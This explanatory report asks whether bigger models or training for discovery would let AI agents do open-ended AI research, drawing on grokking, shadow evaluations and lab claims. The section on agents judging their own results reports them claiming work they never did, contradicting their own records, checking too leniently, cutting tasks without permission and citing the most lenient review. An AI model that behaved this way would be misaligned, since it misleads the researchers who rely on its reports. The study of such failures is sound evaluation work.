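# Would bigger models trained for discovery close the gap in automated AI research?

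## What is AI research automation, and how are the models trained?

AI research automation means AI systems doing AI research themselves, from choosing the question to judging the result. Leading companies have made it a goal. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive expects an automated AI researcher by 2028. The paper defines automation more broadly, as any use of AI to carry out parts of the research process, from a model suggesting a hypothesis to a team of artificial researchers doing everything. By that definition, automation is well under way. Claude, Anthropic's model family, wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*.

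Anthropic divides building a model into engineering (writing the code, setting up the machines, overseeing the training) and research (deciding what experiments to run, interpreting the results, picking the next idea). People keep an advantage in research, which the company attributes to judgement and "research taste", roughly the ability to tell which questions and approaches are worth pursuing before doing the work. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, found a similar split from outside the laboratories. Their agents did all the engineering for two research questions, but researchers who had worked on the same questions rejected both of the resulting papers. In this report, "the gap" means the distance between such agents and a competent researcher. To judge whether bigger models, or models trained differently, would close it, one needs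 to know what a research project consists of and how models are made.

### The steps of a research project

Researchers divide a research project into different steps. Chan and colleagues list four activities: coming up with ideas and ranking them, designing experiments, running them, and analysing the results. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists seven steps for machine learning, including separate steps for gathering data and writing the report. Neither list includes the decision to carry on, change course or give up, although that decision matters a good deal. A six-step division includes it: choose a question, form hypotheses, design experiments, run them, interpret the results, and decide whether to continue.

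A small project at OpenAI went through all six, though not in order. Two researchers there, Yuri Burda and Harri Edwards, wanted to know how many example sums a language model must see before it can add any two numbers, according to MIT Technology Review's *Large language models can do jaw-dropping things. But nobody knows exactly why* (2024). The natural hypothesis is that with enough examples the model stops memorising sums and learns the rule.

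In *Grokking*, the paper that came out of the project, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained a small network on tables of equations in which every number is an arbitrary symbol. The network is given no digits, so it can learn about the numbers only from how they combine. One table, with 97 × 96 = 9,312 equations, covers division modulo 97, which is arithmetic on 97 numbers that wrap round like the hours on a clock. Half of the equations were used for training, and the other half were held back to test whether the network had learned the rule or only memorized the list. The network had about 400,000 parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and the experiment can be repeated on a single graphics processor.

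In the early runs, the models memorised the sums they saw but could not do new ones, and stopping seemed the obvious decision. But Burda and Edwards accidentally left some runs going for days instead of hours, and found that a model had learned to add. The published division experiment followed a similar pattern. The network got the training equations almost perfectly right in under 1,000 training steps, showed very little sign of having learned the rule until about 100,000, and came close to perfect on equations it had not been trained on only near 1,000,000.

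The researchers then ran follow-up experiments to find out why the network learns the rule so late, rather than how many examples it needs. On one table, when the training set held between 25% and 30% of the equations, removing a further 1% lengthened the time to learn the rule by 40 to 50%. Weight decay, which steadily pulls the parameters towards zero, more than halved the number of examples the network needed compared with most other adjustments. For a few operations, the network never learned the rule, even with 95% of the table in training. Other researchers spent years working out how such networks reach their answers. Quanta Magazine (2024) reports that Neel Nanda and colleagues read the parameters of one network and found that it added clock numbers using sines and cosines. A team at MIT then found that some networks use a different procedure.

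A program can compute accuracy on the hidden equations, so a system built to raise that score could have tuned weight decay without help. No such score covered the switch from the first question to the second. The humans made the wrong decision about whether to continue, and it was corrected by luck, so it would be unfair to expect AI agents to show foresight that good researchers don't show either. Burda and Edwards's contribution was to see that an odd result deserved its own study.

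### Tasks with a verifier, and tasks without

A verifier is the program, model, or person that decides whether an attempt succeeded. When the verifier is a program, such as one that runs tests on code or checks a proof, its score is a verifiable reward. Anthropic gives each new model a task that a program can score this way. The model receives code that trains a small AI model and has to speed it up as much as it can, and the faster version must still pass the tests that the original passed. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speedup of about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a speedup of 4 times.

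In open-ended research, success is not defined in advance by a fixed score. Kirgis and colleagues point out that an agent cannot improve step by step against a metric when the task is to choose candidate hypotheses, decide what evidence would settle a question, or recognise that an approach has failed. People can act as verifiers, but they are slow and they disagree. The machine-learning conference NeurIPS twice had two committees review the same papers, and Kirgis and colleagues report that the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions and that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a second round. A discovery, meaning a result that is new to public knowledge and holds up when checked, is harder still to verify because there is no known answer to compare it with.

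### From pretraining to a research agent

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 experts, describes the stages in which developers build a model. The first and largest is pretraining. The network reads a huge body of text and at each point assigns probabilities to what might come next. If it gave probability *p* to the piece of text that followed, its error is −log *p*, which is about 0.7 for a probability of one half and about 4.6 for one in a hundred. Training repeatedly adjusts the network's parameters to reduce the average error. A quantity that training raises or lowers in this way is called a training objective. Pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. It produces a base model, which is very good at continuing text but not yet much use as an assistant.

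Post-training turns the base model into something people can use. Some of it is further imitation, on examples that developers have picked. The rest is mostly reinforcement learning, in which the model makes attempts and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The scores may come from human preferences, usually through a reward model, a second model that developers train to imitate recorded human judgements so that nobody has to read every answer. They may also come from a verifier. For example, the model gets a maths problem with a known answer and writes many attempts at it, each with its own chain of reasoning. The verifier marks them, and the training procedure adjusts the parameters to make the reasoning in successful attempts more probable and the reasoning in failed ones less probable. After many thousands of problems, the model reasons at greater length and gets more of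 them right. But if every attempt at a problem fails, there is no success to reinforce, and the model learns nothing useful from that problem.

The last stage adds a scaffold and leaves the model's parameters unchanged. A scaffold is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and instructions, making it an agent. A well-known example is The AI Scientist, a research system from the company Sakana. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026) describes how its manager program takes the model through four stages: a preliminary investigation, tuning, the main experiments, and tests of what each component contributes. The last two end when the computing budget runs out, so a budget rule in the scaffold partly determines whether the work continues.

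Scaffolds can also affect which questions an agent picks, as Fujimura (2026) noticed while building the one described in *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*. He points out that in earlier demonstrations people still chose the research area and decided which outputs to show. His system gives a general coding agent some 7,300 words of instructions, and uses a second model to criticise its candidate questions and a third to review the paper. When the instructions named computer science as the field, 7 of the 15 candidate questions in one run concerned compression, storage, caching or duplicate data, which closely resembled the constraints the instructions had placed on the run. Fujimura then removed the field and added a hint about societal problems, among other edits. With the new instructions, 14 of the same model's 15 candidates concerned such problems, and it chose to study pollutants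 in drinking water. Fujimura acknowledges that these were development runs without controls. Still, an agent's choice of question seems to depend heavily on a sentence or two of its instructions, so a comparison between two models has to use the same scaffold for both to reveal much about the models.

### What "bigger" can mean

Most literally, a "bigger" model has more parameters. The grokking network had 400,000, while Kimi K3, a July 2026 model whose parameters anyone can download, has 2.8 trillion according to *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026), or seven million times as many. "Bigger" can also mean more training data or more training compute, the total calculation used in training, which rises with the number of parameters and the amount of text. People also use it to mean more computation after training, when a model reasons for longer or makes more attempts at the same problem.

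Outsiders now mostly have to guess the parameter counts of the best models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose parameter counts, dataset sizes or training duration for several of their most resource-intensive systems, according to Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026). The parameter counts that developers do report have stayed near a trillion for three years, while training compute, which outsiders can estimate, has kept rising. Parameter count is also a poor guide to ability. OLMo 3.1 Think has nearly 90 times fewer parameters than Grok 4, yet Stanford HAI reports that it achieves comparable results on several benchmarks through careful selection of its data. "Comparable" slightly overstates the results, since in HAI's chart of one mathematics contest OLMo 3 comes last with 78%, while the others score more than 91%. But if parameter count determined ability, a 90-fold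 difference should produce a larger gap than that.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that since January 2025, gains in AI capabilities have come increasingly from post-training and from computation at the time of use, and less from model size alone. The two methods tend to be used together. OpenAI's o1, released in December 2024, did better at mathematics and code because it reasoned for longer before answering and OpenAI had trained it to use the extra time well.

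### Two claims and their combination

People who say that the next models will do research on their own may have any of the following in mind.

- *The size claim*: keep the present training objectives, make the models bigger in one or more of the four senses, and the gap closes.
- *The training claim*: keep the models at their present size, train them for discovery, and the gap closes.
- *The combined claim*: do both, and the gap closes, even if neither would have been enough.

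The line between size and training has to be set by convention. This report counts a longer run of reinforcement learning on the same maths and coding tasks as an increase in size, because it uses more compute on an old objective. Rewarding a model for something developers have not rewarded before counts as a change in training, however short the run.

In his May 2026 essay *Automating AI Research*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark comes close to claiming that bigger models would close the gap. He writes that if scaling trends continue, models may get creative enough to stand in for human researchers in proposing new lines of work, but he doesn't say which quantity has to scale. He also argues that the field advances mostly by enlarging a system that works, seeing what breaks and fixing it, so fairly uncreative models could still push AI forward. This second argument suggests that the gap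 matters less than it seems, even if it never narrows.

Anthropic calls it "genuinely unclear" whether today's training methods and architectures could produce the missing judgement. It allows that more compute and data might never do so, in which case the field would need a new idea, perhaps a replacement for the transformer, the network design behind all current frontier models. If the architecture is the obstacle, all three claims are false. But Anthropic thinks such a stall is unlikely, because every capability it can measure has so far followed the same upward curve, and it suggests that models may acquire research taste later, as they have other skills they once lacked. Anthropic sells these models and so has an interest in that view, though this doesn't make the view wrong.

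The curve plots successive products, so it is weak evidence for what caused the improvement. Anthropic may have changed the number of parameters, the data, the reinforcement learning or all three between the Claude model that achieved a speedup of 3 times and the one that achieved 52, and outsiders cannot tell how much each change contributed. Researchers could test the size claim by training models of several sizes in the same way and comparing them, and the training claim by varying only the reward on a single base model. If larger models did better in the first experiment, the effect of a new reward would still be unknown. Success with a new reward in the second would not show whether a larger model would have done as well.

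The two results also can't simply be added together. Suppose, using invented figures, that developers find a reward for discovery and let a model make 64 attempts at a problem. If each attempt has one chance in 10,000 of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9999⁶⁴, or about 0.6%, so training has almost nothing to reinforce. If a larger model has one chance in 20 per attempt, the figure is 1 − 0.95⁶⁴, or about 96%, and the same reward can be used to reinforce its successes. A failure to train a small model for discovery would therefore count against the training claim at that size, but it would not refute the combined claim.

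## What can AI agents not yet do as researchers?

Whether bigger models or training for discovery would close the gap depends on what agents get wrong. In the closest look so far, Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two research questions in mid-2026 and spent over a hundred hours reading the logs. In their method, called a shadow evaluation, an agent works on the central question of a paper that is not yet public, and the paper's authors grade the result as they would a conference submission. The agent can't look up the answer, and the graders have already spent months on the question.

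Both questions came from submissions to NeurIPS 2026. One, from the UK AI Security Institute, was about language models' "personas", which are stable ways of behaving, such as being cheerful or cautious. The agent had to find out whether researchers can treat a persona as a position in a space of traits and shift it by changing the model's parameters. The other, from the University of Toronto, was about models such as TabPFN, which read a table of labelled examples and predict the labels of new rows without further training. These models give no warning when the new rows differ from the examples in ways that make predictions worse. The agent had to design an alarm that goes off when accuracy drops but not when the data change harmlessly, without seeing the correct labels for the new rows.

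The agents used Claude Opus 4.8 in a general-purpose scaffold called OpenClaw. Each had six days, $3,000 of credit for Anthropic's models, additional credit for graphics processors, and open access to the web. An agent could delegate work to subagents, which are separate copies of the model with their own instructions. One subagent acted as a referee and received only the finished paper. The human team stepped in three times: to work around a bug in the scaffold, to add a sixth day when the drafts were still weak after five, and to ask for a more readable rewrite.

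The graders gave the personas paper 2 out of 6 and the TabPFN paper 1 out of 6, a reject and a strong reject.

The agents still did many things well. They wrote large literature reviews, ran hundreds of experiments, and repaired their own machines when four rented processors kept crashing. Neither agent got stuck in a loop of errors it couldn't resolve, though nine of the eleven collaborators who answered the question beforehand had expected this to happen. Both graders found that the agents' first hypotheses resembled the graders' own early approaches. One side result surprised the personas grader. Earlier work had found that training a model on harmful answers in one narrow area can make it behave badly in many others, but the agent found that training on the style of such answers alone didn't have this effect.

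### Dropping ideas too early and projects never

The TabPFN agent was supposed to design an alarm that used signals from inside the model. It considered six approaches and rejected them all within fourteen hours, with more than 100 hours left. It then argued that no internal signal could work and wrote that up as a negative result. Viet Nguyen, who graded the paper, called this a "proof by example" fallacy, since a handful of failures doesn't show that something is impossible, though he agreed from his own experience that the signals the agent tried don't work. The agent instead proposed an alarm that used only the model's predictions, which Nguyen recognised as an existing method. This alarm scored 0.76 on artificially altered data and 0.60 on data that had changed naturally, on a scale where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1.

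The personas agent planned to spend about 42 hours exploring and comparing three methods. After a quick test of the first gave some positive results, it dropped the other two and finished exploring in five hours. It picked five traits by hand and measured each mainly by counting words typical of that trait, although it had trained the model on text full of those same words. A later comparison with a rival method, on an equal training budget, overturned the paper's main claim, and the agent's final paper claimed less.

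In both runs the agent started with its most ambitious hypothesis, tested it on small or artificial data, and gave it up on weak evidence. David Africa, who graded the personas paper, observed that the hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting" as the agent discarded each one. Yet neither agent abandoned its whole approach and started again. Either could have given the question to a subagent that hadn't seen the failed attempts, but the agents rarely used subagents this way. Good researchers also drop ideas too soon, and Burda and Edwards would have missed grokking if they had remembered to stop their runs. But the agents' failure to start over is harder to excuse, because they had days left and money to spend, and reviewers had repeatedly told them that the current approach wasn't working.

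AI agents struggle even when they have a score to improve. For *ResearchGym*, Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) took five highly rated conference papers from 2025, removed each paper's proposed method, and left the data, older methods and scoring scripts in place. The agent had to invent a new method and could check its score at any time. An agent built on GPT-5 made three attempts at each paper and beat the older methods in 1 of 15 runs. On average it completed only 26.5% of the 39 sub-tasks, and its results stopped improving after about nine hours. The reported failures included impatience and overconfidence in weak hypotheses, much as in the shadow evaluations.

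GPT-5 was released in August 2025, and each run gave the agent only 12 to 24 hours on one graphics processor and $10 to $20 of credit, so one success in 15 runs is a poor guide to what the best agents would score now. The successful run also beat the human researchers' method. One success in 15 is enough for reinforcement learning if a program can detect it.

### Judging their own results

Over some fifteen rounds of revision, the referee subagents never recommended acceptance, and they found many of the faults that the human graders found later. One objected that the failure of six statistics does not show that every statistic would fail, which is Nguyen's main criticism. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. They gave fatal and minor objections about equal weight, and when outside review tools disagreed, both agents cited the most lenient verdict in their final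 reports. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that AI reviews of this quality might serve as a training signal, but the referees reviewed only two papers, both bad, so we can't tell whether they would also reject good ones.

Newer models show the same weakness. In *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) worked with ten scientists, most of them with ties to US national laboratories. For each of 15 papers, a scientist supplied an unpublished direction for a follow-up study and the conditions a good follow-up would have to meet. Nine agents, including ones built on GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, received each paper, its code and data, and all the conditions in advance. They wrote 135 follow-ups, and none met every condition.

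Most of the papers were not trustworthy. In 90 of them the text did not match the code, in 85 the reported numbers contradicted the records, and 68 claimed work that the agent had not done. Some of this was careless checking. Claude Fable 5 planned to test four families of functions at two settings, but scheduled them at only one. It then wrote a program to check that everything had run, but took the list of experiments from the faulty schedule instead of the original plan, so the program reported 41 out of 41 runs complete while four planned experiments were missing. Lee and colleagues read the records of 64 runs and found that the agent checked its work too leniently in 58, failed to fix a known shortfall in 34, and cut down the task without permission in 21.

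The zero pass rate makes the agents look worse than they are. Of the 135 papers, 128 lacked required files or records, such as a dated plan written before the evaluation, and good human papers might well fail on such points too. Fewer papers, 83, missed the scientific targets. The share of individual conditions that each agent met is more informative.

| Model | Honesty conditions met | Scientific and completeness conditions met | Papers with no honesty failure |
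|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 65% | 60% | 0 of 15 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 60% | 67% | 0 of 15 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 67% | 71% | 0 of 15 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 90% | 80% | 4 of 15 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89% | 75% | 6 of 15 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 98% | 84% | 11 of 15 |

Opus 4.8, the model in the shadow evaluations, is near the bottom of this group. Its direct successor, Opus 5, met slightly fewer of the honesty conditions, but Opus 5.5 and the two GPT models did much better on every measure. We can't tell from these figures whether size or training produced the improvement. A weakness of the design is that GPT-6 Astra graded all the papers, including its own.

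Kirgis and colleagues, by contrast, found no significant cheating by Opus 4.8. Their agents dropped attractive claims when the evidence went against them. Subagents did invent or misreport results five times, but the main agent was told to double-check their work and caught every case. The two findings probably conflict less than they seem to, because Kirgis and colleagues were looking for deception, whereas Lee and colleagues counted any mismatch, including innocent ones.

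### Time, money and instructions

Both Opus 4.8 agents finished with more than half of their credit for model use unspent. One declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, just after its own referee had rejected the paper again. To check whether the scaffold was the cause, Kirgis and colleagues repeated the TabPFN project with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold. This agent instead spent the entire $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out hypotheses, which left little for a proper experiment or for writing the paper, though nearly 100 hours remained. It did find and use a dataset that had changed naturally, which the Opus agent on that project had barely done. Otherwise the result was much the same, with experiments too small to settle anything and no new contribution.

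Kirgis and colleagues think that agents misjudge their resources because they learned from human writing. An agent can revise a paper hundreds of times in an afternoon, which a person can't, but it doesn't seem to take this into account. More time alone is unlikely to help, because when Lee and colleagues set no time limit, an agent's longer runs did no better than its shorter ones.

The agents also lost track of their instructions. They ignored rules about how long to explore, and one never used its paid credit for the best review tool. Both papers ran past nine pages, so NeurIPS would have rejected them without review. On a project lasting several days, the scaffold has to keep compressing the record of earlier work to fit the model's memory, and rules seem to get lost in the process. This looks more like a software problem than a lack of research ability. After the first trial runs, Kirgis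 and colleagues asked Claude Fable 5 to improve the scaffold, but it made sweeping changes based on single examples, and the main problems remained.

### Choosing the question

In all of these tests, people supplied the question or the goal. There is less evidence on agents that choose their own. Fujimura had two AI models review five papers by agents that had picked their own questions. On a five-point scale, the two models gave the papers 4.4 and 3.8 for correctness, but only 3.0 and 2.2 for novelty. In 19 of the 20 reviews, the reviewer judged that a reader could partly predict the main answer from the study's design. This suggests that the questions were dull, although AI reviewers may not be good judges of novelty.

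People can also misjudge an idea before anyone has tried it. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), a survey, describes an experiment in which reviewers rated a language model's ideas as more novel but less feasible than researchers' ideas. When experts carried out both sets of ideas, the advantage in novelty disappeared, and reviewers rated the finished human projects higher. The models in that experiment are now old, and the survey found no later results. Still, the experiment suggests some caution about Nguyen and Africa's praise for the agents' opening hypotheses. A hypothesis can sound like an expert's and still lead nowhere, and an agent with research taste would predict some of those failures.

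### How strong is the outside evidence?

Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. The graders had also already answered the same questions in their own way, so they might have marked down an agent that took a good but different approach. Africa, for example, remarked that the agent's paper missed the point of his own team's paper, though he said he would leave that comment out of a real review. No human researcher tried either question in six days, so we don't know how well a competent person would have done. The agents also had to submit a paper and couldn't report that they had nothing worth publishing, which may have pushed the TabPFN agent towards its bold negative claim.

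Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that some of their core team think runaway self-improvement by AI is unlikely to happen soon, and that this could have affected both the design and the interpretation of their study. To limit the problem, they brought in coauthors with other views, published most of their materials, and asked twelve collaborators for predictions before the runs. The median prediction was a 30% chance that the agents would get a weak accept or better. Seven of the twelve expected any failure to come from a lack of creativity and judgement, and Kirgis and colleagues interpret the failures that occurred in the same way.

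Some of the coauthors disagree with that interpretation. They see errors of reasoning, or what they call epistemic lock-in, in which an agent settles on a view and can't take in evidence against it. Rewarding an agent for starting over might achieve a lot if it has good ideas but won't leave its current path, but would achieve little if it has run out of good ideas. The strong opening hypotheses suggest lock-in, while Africa's remark about increasingly dull ones suggests a shortage of ideas. Giving the same question to many fresh agents, and checking whether any of them finds a route that the stuck agent missed, would help to show which explanation is right.

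Kirgis and colleagues plan to test more papers with GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5. Testing Fable 5 will be difficult, because Anthropic deliberately limits what it will do in frontier AI research. According to *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, automatic filters screen every prompt for questions about AI model engineering, among other subjects. Flagged prompts never reach Fable 5, and the user gets either a refusal or an answer from a weaker model. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, that model is Opus 4.8, so an outsider trying to test Fable 5 on AI research may end up testing Opus 4.8, which has already failed. None of the tests above includes Claude Fable 5.2, which had taken first place on a widely used index of model ability, as PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reported in November 2026.

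### What the laboratories report

The companies can test their own models without such restrictions, and they report very different figures. In *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, Campbell (2026) reports that, by Anthropic's estimate, Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. People still supervise the work Claude leads, and Anthropic used its own models to rate who was leading. In July, the company had assessed Claude Opus 5 as "not close to substituting for" its research scientists and engineers, according to its safety report on that model. Both statements can be true, because a model can lead many supervised tasks without being able to replace the person who decides which tasks are worth doing.

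OpenAI has made a similar claim about GPT-5.6 Sol, which it says helped train a smaller model and saved its researchers several weeks. Kirgis and colleagues point out that OpenAI's 81-page safety document for the release doesn't mention this.

METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, provided a better check in November 2026. Anthropic let METR interview staff and examine internal data, including results for unreleased models. METR concluded that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* gives the central estimate as 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributes about 80% of the current gain to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, but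 considers that share very uncertain.

The speed-up seems real, but it doesn't show that the gap has closed. Anthropic's researchers use the models mainly as assistants. According to a summary by Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, METR found that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own, though it saw signs that fully autonomous contributions might soon matter more. Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. McCandlish says the details would help competitors go faster, which is plausible but also convenient for Anthropic.

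### Does the gap matter?

Anthropic argues, much as Clark does, that AI research would speed up a great deal even if agents never learned to choose good questions. Ideas that change the whole field, such as the transformer, arrive years apart, and agents are already good at the incremental work in between. If people only have to set directions, which is a few per cent of the work, each of them can steer far more research than before. Anthropic also sees early signs that Claude is getting better at choosing the next step in a research session, which would shrink people's share of the work further.

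One experiment tested whether a weaker AI model can supervise a stronger one. The researchers measured the gap between the weak model's performance alone and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers, then scored new methods by how much of that gap they closed. Two people closed about 23% of it in a week. A team of Claude agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined running time and about $18,000 of computing. The agents designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and defined the score, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

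Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who are on the core team behind the shadow evaluations, take the opposite view in AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*. They accept that agents will bring fast progress wherever a program can measure success, such as in making existing systems cheaper to run, but they don't think this will lead to broad self-improvement, in which AI systems keep producing successors that are better in every area. Even if agents learned to do open-ended research, another bottleneck might then slow progress, such as a shortage of computing power or the need to collect data from the physical world, and such bottlenecks usually can't be seen until earlier ones are gone.

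Kapoor and Narayanan appeal to Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. If a fraction *p* of the work becomes *s* times faster and the rest does not, the whole becomes 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times faster. If agents do half of the work and make that half 100 times faster, research as a whole goes about twice as fast. If they do the same for 95% of the work, it goes about 17 times as fast. Anthropic's argument is consistent with the law, because it assumes that the human part is only a few per cent. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about how much of the work depends on judgement that agents lack, and whether that will change.

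Experience at Anthropic suggests that the part of the work agents don't speed up is still large. In informal polls in October, some employees estimated that the latest model made them up to 12 times faster, while METR found that the company as a whole was moving at about twice its earlier pace. By Amdahl's law, the two figures are consistent if agents were speeding up about half of the work. This estimate is very rough because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them, and not everyone gave such a high figure. The law also leaves out the effect of poor judgement. The TabPFN agent ran its experiments quickly and competently, but it spent most of its six days on a direction that was not worth pursuing, and running the same experiments faster would not have fixed the paper.

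Economists have started to treat the two kinds of progress separately. Kirgis and colleagues report that *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), by Tom Cunningham and colleagues at the Elasticity Institute, distinguishes "narrow" from "broad" AI capabilities and considers what would happen if only the narrow ones improved faster. Cunningham and colleagues also call for more data on where AI falls short of human researchers across the full range of their work. METR's estimate can't provide that data because it rests on an index of tasks that are easy to check, and METR warns that such an index may exaggerate how much the models have improved.

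## Why might the gap be a matter of training not yet tried?

Developers have trained models to continue text, to please the people who rate their answers, and to pass tests that a program can score, but have hardly ever trained them to discover things. On one view, this explains the whole gap, and the agents in the shadow evaluations failed because nobody had trained them for the job.

1. Models acquire the abilities that their training rewards.
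2. Almost no training so far has rewarded discovery.
3. Other abilities that people once thought out of reach arrived when developers trained for them.
4. So missing training explains models' weak creative reasoning better than a fundamental limit does.

Premises 1 and 2 are empirical. Premise 1 is too strong unless it adds that the model occasionally succeeds, because reinforcement learning can only strengthen what a model already does some of the time. Premise 2 is hard to check because it concerns the private practice of a few companies. It also depends on what counts as rewarding discovery. For example, a model that practises proving theorems earns the same reward whether the theorem is old or new.

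Premise 3 rests on a list of past cases, each of which has to be checked against the evidence. The inductive step from those cases to research is only as strong as the resemblance between research and the abilities on the list. Step 4 is a choice of the better of two explanations, so it could be wrong if there is a third.

Even if the gap exists because models haven't been trained for discovery, it doesn't follow that developers can provide that training. They would need a reward that goes up when a model makes a discovery and rarely otherwise, and the model would have to earn it often enough to learn.

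### Patel's question

Much of this debate goes back to an interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast in August 2023. The host, Dwarkesh Patel, asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, why models that had memorised nearly everything people have written down had not made one new connection that led to a discovery. Patel thought a moderately intelligent person who knew that much would notice that two things cause the same symptom and see a possible cure.

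Amodei agreed that models had made no big discoveries. He thought this was mainly because their skill was still too low, and that it would rise with scaling, which is a version of the size claim. But he admitted that he couldn't really explain why the models' huge advantage in knowledge didn't make up for their lack of skill. He guessed that a discovery needs both knowledge and skill. He expected discoveries to come first in biology, since it depends more on knowing many facts and less on deriving a formula.

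The economist Alex Tabarrok had a different answer in 2023: "I think they have, we just haven't asked them." By February 2025, in Marginal Revolution's *Dwarkesh's Question*, he found this less clear and reported Patel's remark that nobody had given a good answer. The problem with his 2023 answer is that tens of millions of people had put chatbots to serious use since November 2022, and some of them would presumably have noticed a breakthrough.

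When Patel posted the question on Twitter, the most popular reply came from Eric Michaud, a graduate student at MIT, according to Noah Carl in the magazine Aporia. Michaud pointed to the training, speculating that a model trained only to predict the next piece of human text may have little use for the procedures behind higher cognition.

An invented example shows how weak the incentive could be. Suppose one piece of text in every million calls for a good scientist's reasoning, and a model with that reasoning gives the piece a probability of 0.5, while an ordinary model gives it 0.01. The better reasoning lowers the error on that piece by about 3.9, or 0.0000039 averaged over the million. Making every ordinary piece of text 0.001% more likely would lower the average error by 0.00001, more than twice as much.

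Amodei had made a remark in the interview that points the other way. He suggested that as models improve, the little error that remains matters more, and that the last of it may be what separates a physics paper by Einstein from one by another physicist. If he is right, pretraining does reward scientific reasoning, but only once the model has learned nearly everything else.

Michaud's answer was about pretraining, and developers have since added a great deal of reinforcement learning. In *Knowledge-Creating LLMs*, Tom Cunningham (2026) uses this change to argue for premise 1. He argues that models that learn from human judgement can reach the limits of human expertise but rarely exceed them, so their main economic use is to share what people already know. He thinks models can exceed those limits if they learn from a source of truth outside human opinion, such as a proof checker or a stopwatch.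 He observes that announcements of discoveries multiplied over the same eighteen months that this kind of training became popular.

METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) offers the same explanation as one possibility and refers readers to Cunningham's essay, so the two count as one argument. In April 2025 Patel could still say that, as far as he knew, models had not made "a single new discovery", but a little over a year later that was plainly out of date. The timing fits the explanation, but over those months models also became larger, reasoned for longer and had more users.

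### Gwern's daydreaming loop

A third answer is that models lack some process that researchers have. Gwern's essay *LLM Daydreaming* describes two differences. The first is that a model's parameters stay fixed while people use it, so it learns nothing lasting from its own work. Gwern knows of nobody who made a major discovery while unable to form new memories. The second is that people keep thinking when they have no task, while a model runs only when somebody prompts it. A set of brain regions called the default mode network is active when we rest, and ideas sometimes surface that are unrelated to what we were doing.

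Gwern proposes a loop that would give a model something similar:

1. Draw two stored ideas at random from a database.
2. Have a model look for a connection between them that isn't obvious, such as an analogy, a hypothesis or a research question.
3. Have a second model act as critic and score the result from 1 to 10 for novelty, coherence and usefulness.
4. Put the results that pass back into the database, where later draws can combine them with other ideas.

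The last step lets the loop build complicated ideas while handling only two at once, because it can later combine a stored combination with a third idea. Gwern thinks the loop could work because judging something is often easier than producing it. For example, most people can laugh at a pun they could not have made up.

The loop is expensive because almost every pair is worthless. A database of 100,000 ideas contains about five billion pairs, and there may be no quick way to skip the dull ones, since the best connections could be between ideas that look unrelated. Gwern's rough upper bound, by analogy with the human brain, is 20 units of background thinking for each unit of ordinary work. He also suggests a good system might cost a hundred times as much per task as the model alone. Both figures are guesses, and they aren't very consistent with each other. Few customers would pay so much for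 an occasional insight, so he expects AI companies to run such loops themselves and train cheaper models on the results.

An anonymous website, *Daydream // Residue*, documents a small version. Its program runs on a schedule, samples saved notes and articles, and looks for mechanisms that appear in unrelated fields under different names. Most runs produce nothing, much as Gwern expected.

The loop's weak point is its critic. If the critic can't tell a deep connection from a glib one, the database fills up with glib ones, which the loop then combines. Gwern sees this danger and wonders whether something outside the system would have to check each idea before it is stored. The loop was supposed to make up for a lack of research taste, but the critic needs a good deal of that taste to work.

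Gwern's proposal also competes with the training argument. The loop is a scaffold, and in its simplest form it doesn't change the model's parameters. If it made an existing model start producing discoveries, the model would have lacked a process, and step 4 would be wrong even though premises 1 to 3 were true. If companies then train models on what the loop finds, they will be combining the two ideas.

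### The argument on LessWrong

Cole Wyeth argued on LessWrong, an internet forum about AI and reasoning, that language models had never done anything important. He wrote that they had proved no theorem anyone cared about and had contributed no new insight to any science. Abram Demski thought this might be false and asked other members for counterexamples.

One member began with a rumour about a chemist who was stuck on one step of a synthesis. A model reportedly gave a plausible explanation of the problem and proposed a change that worked, and the chemist could not find the idea anywhere else. Other members mentioned FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system in which a model wrote millions of programs, a few of which solved a known problem in combinatorics. Sceptics replied that one lucky suggestion means little if models make hundreds that fail, and that the model in FunSearch was one part of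 a larger search.

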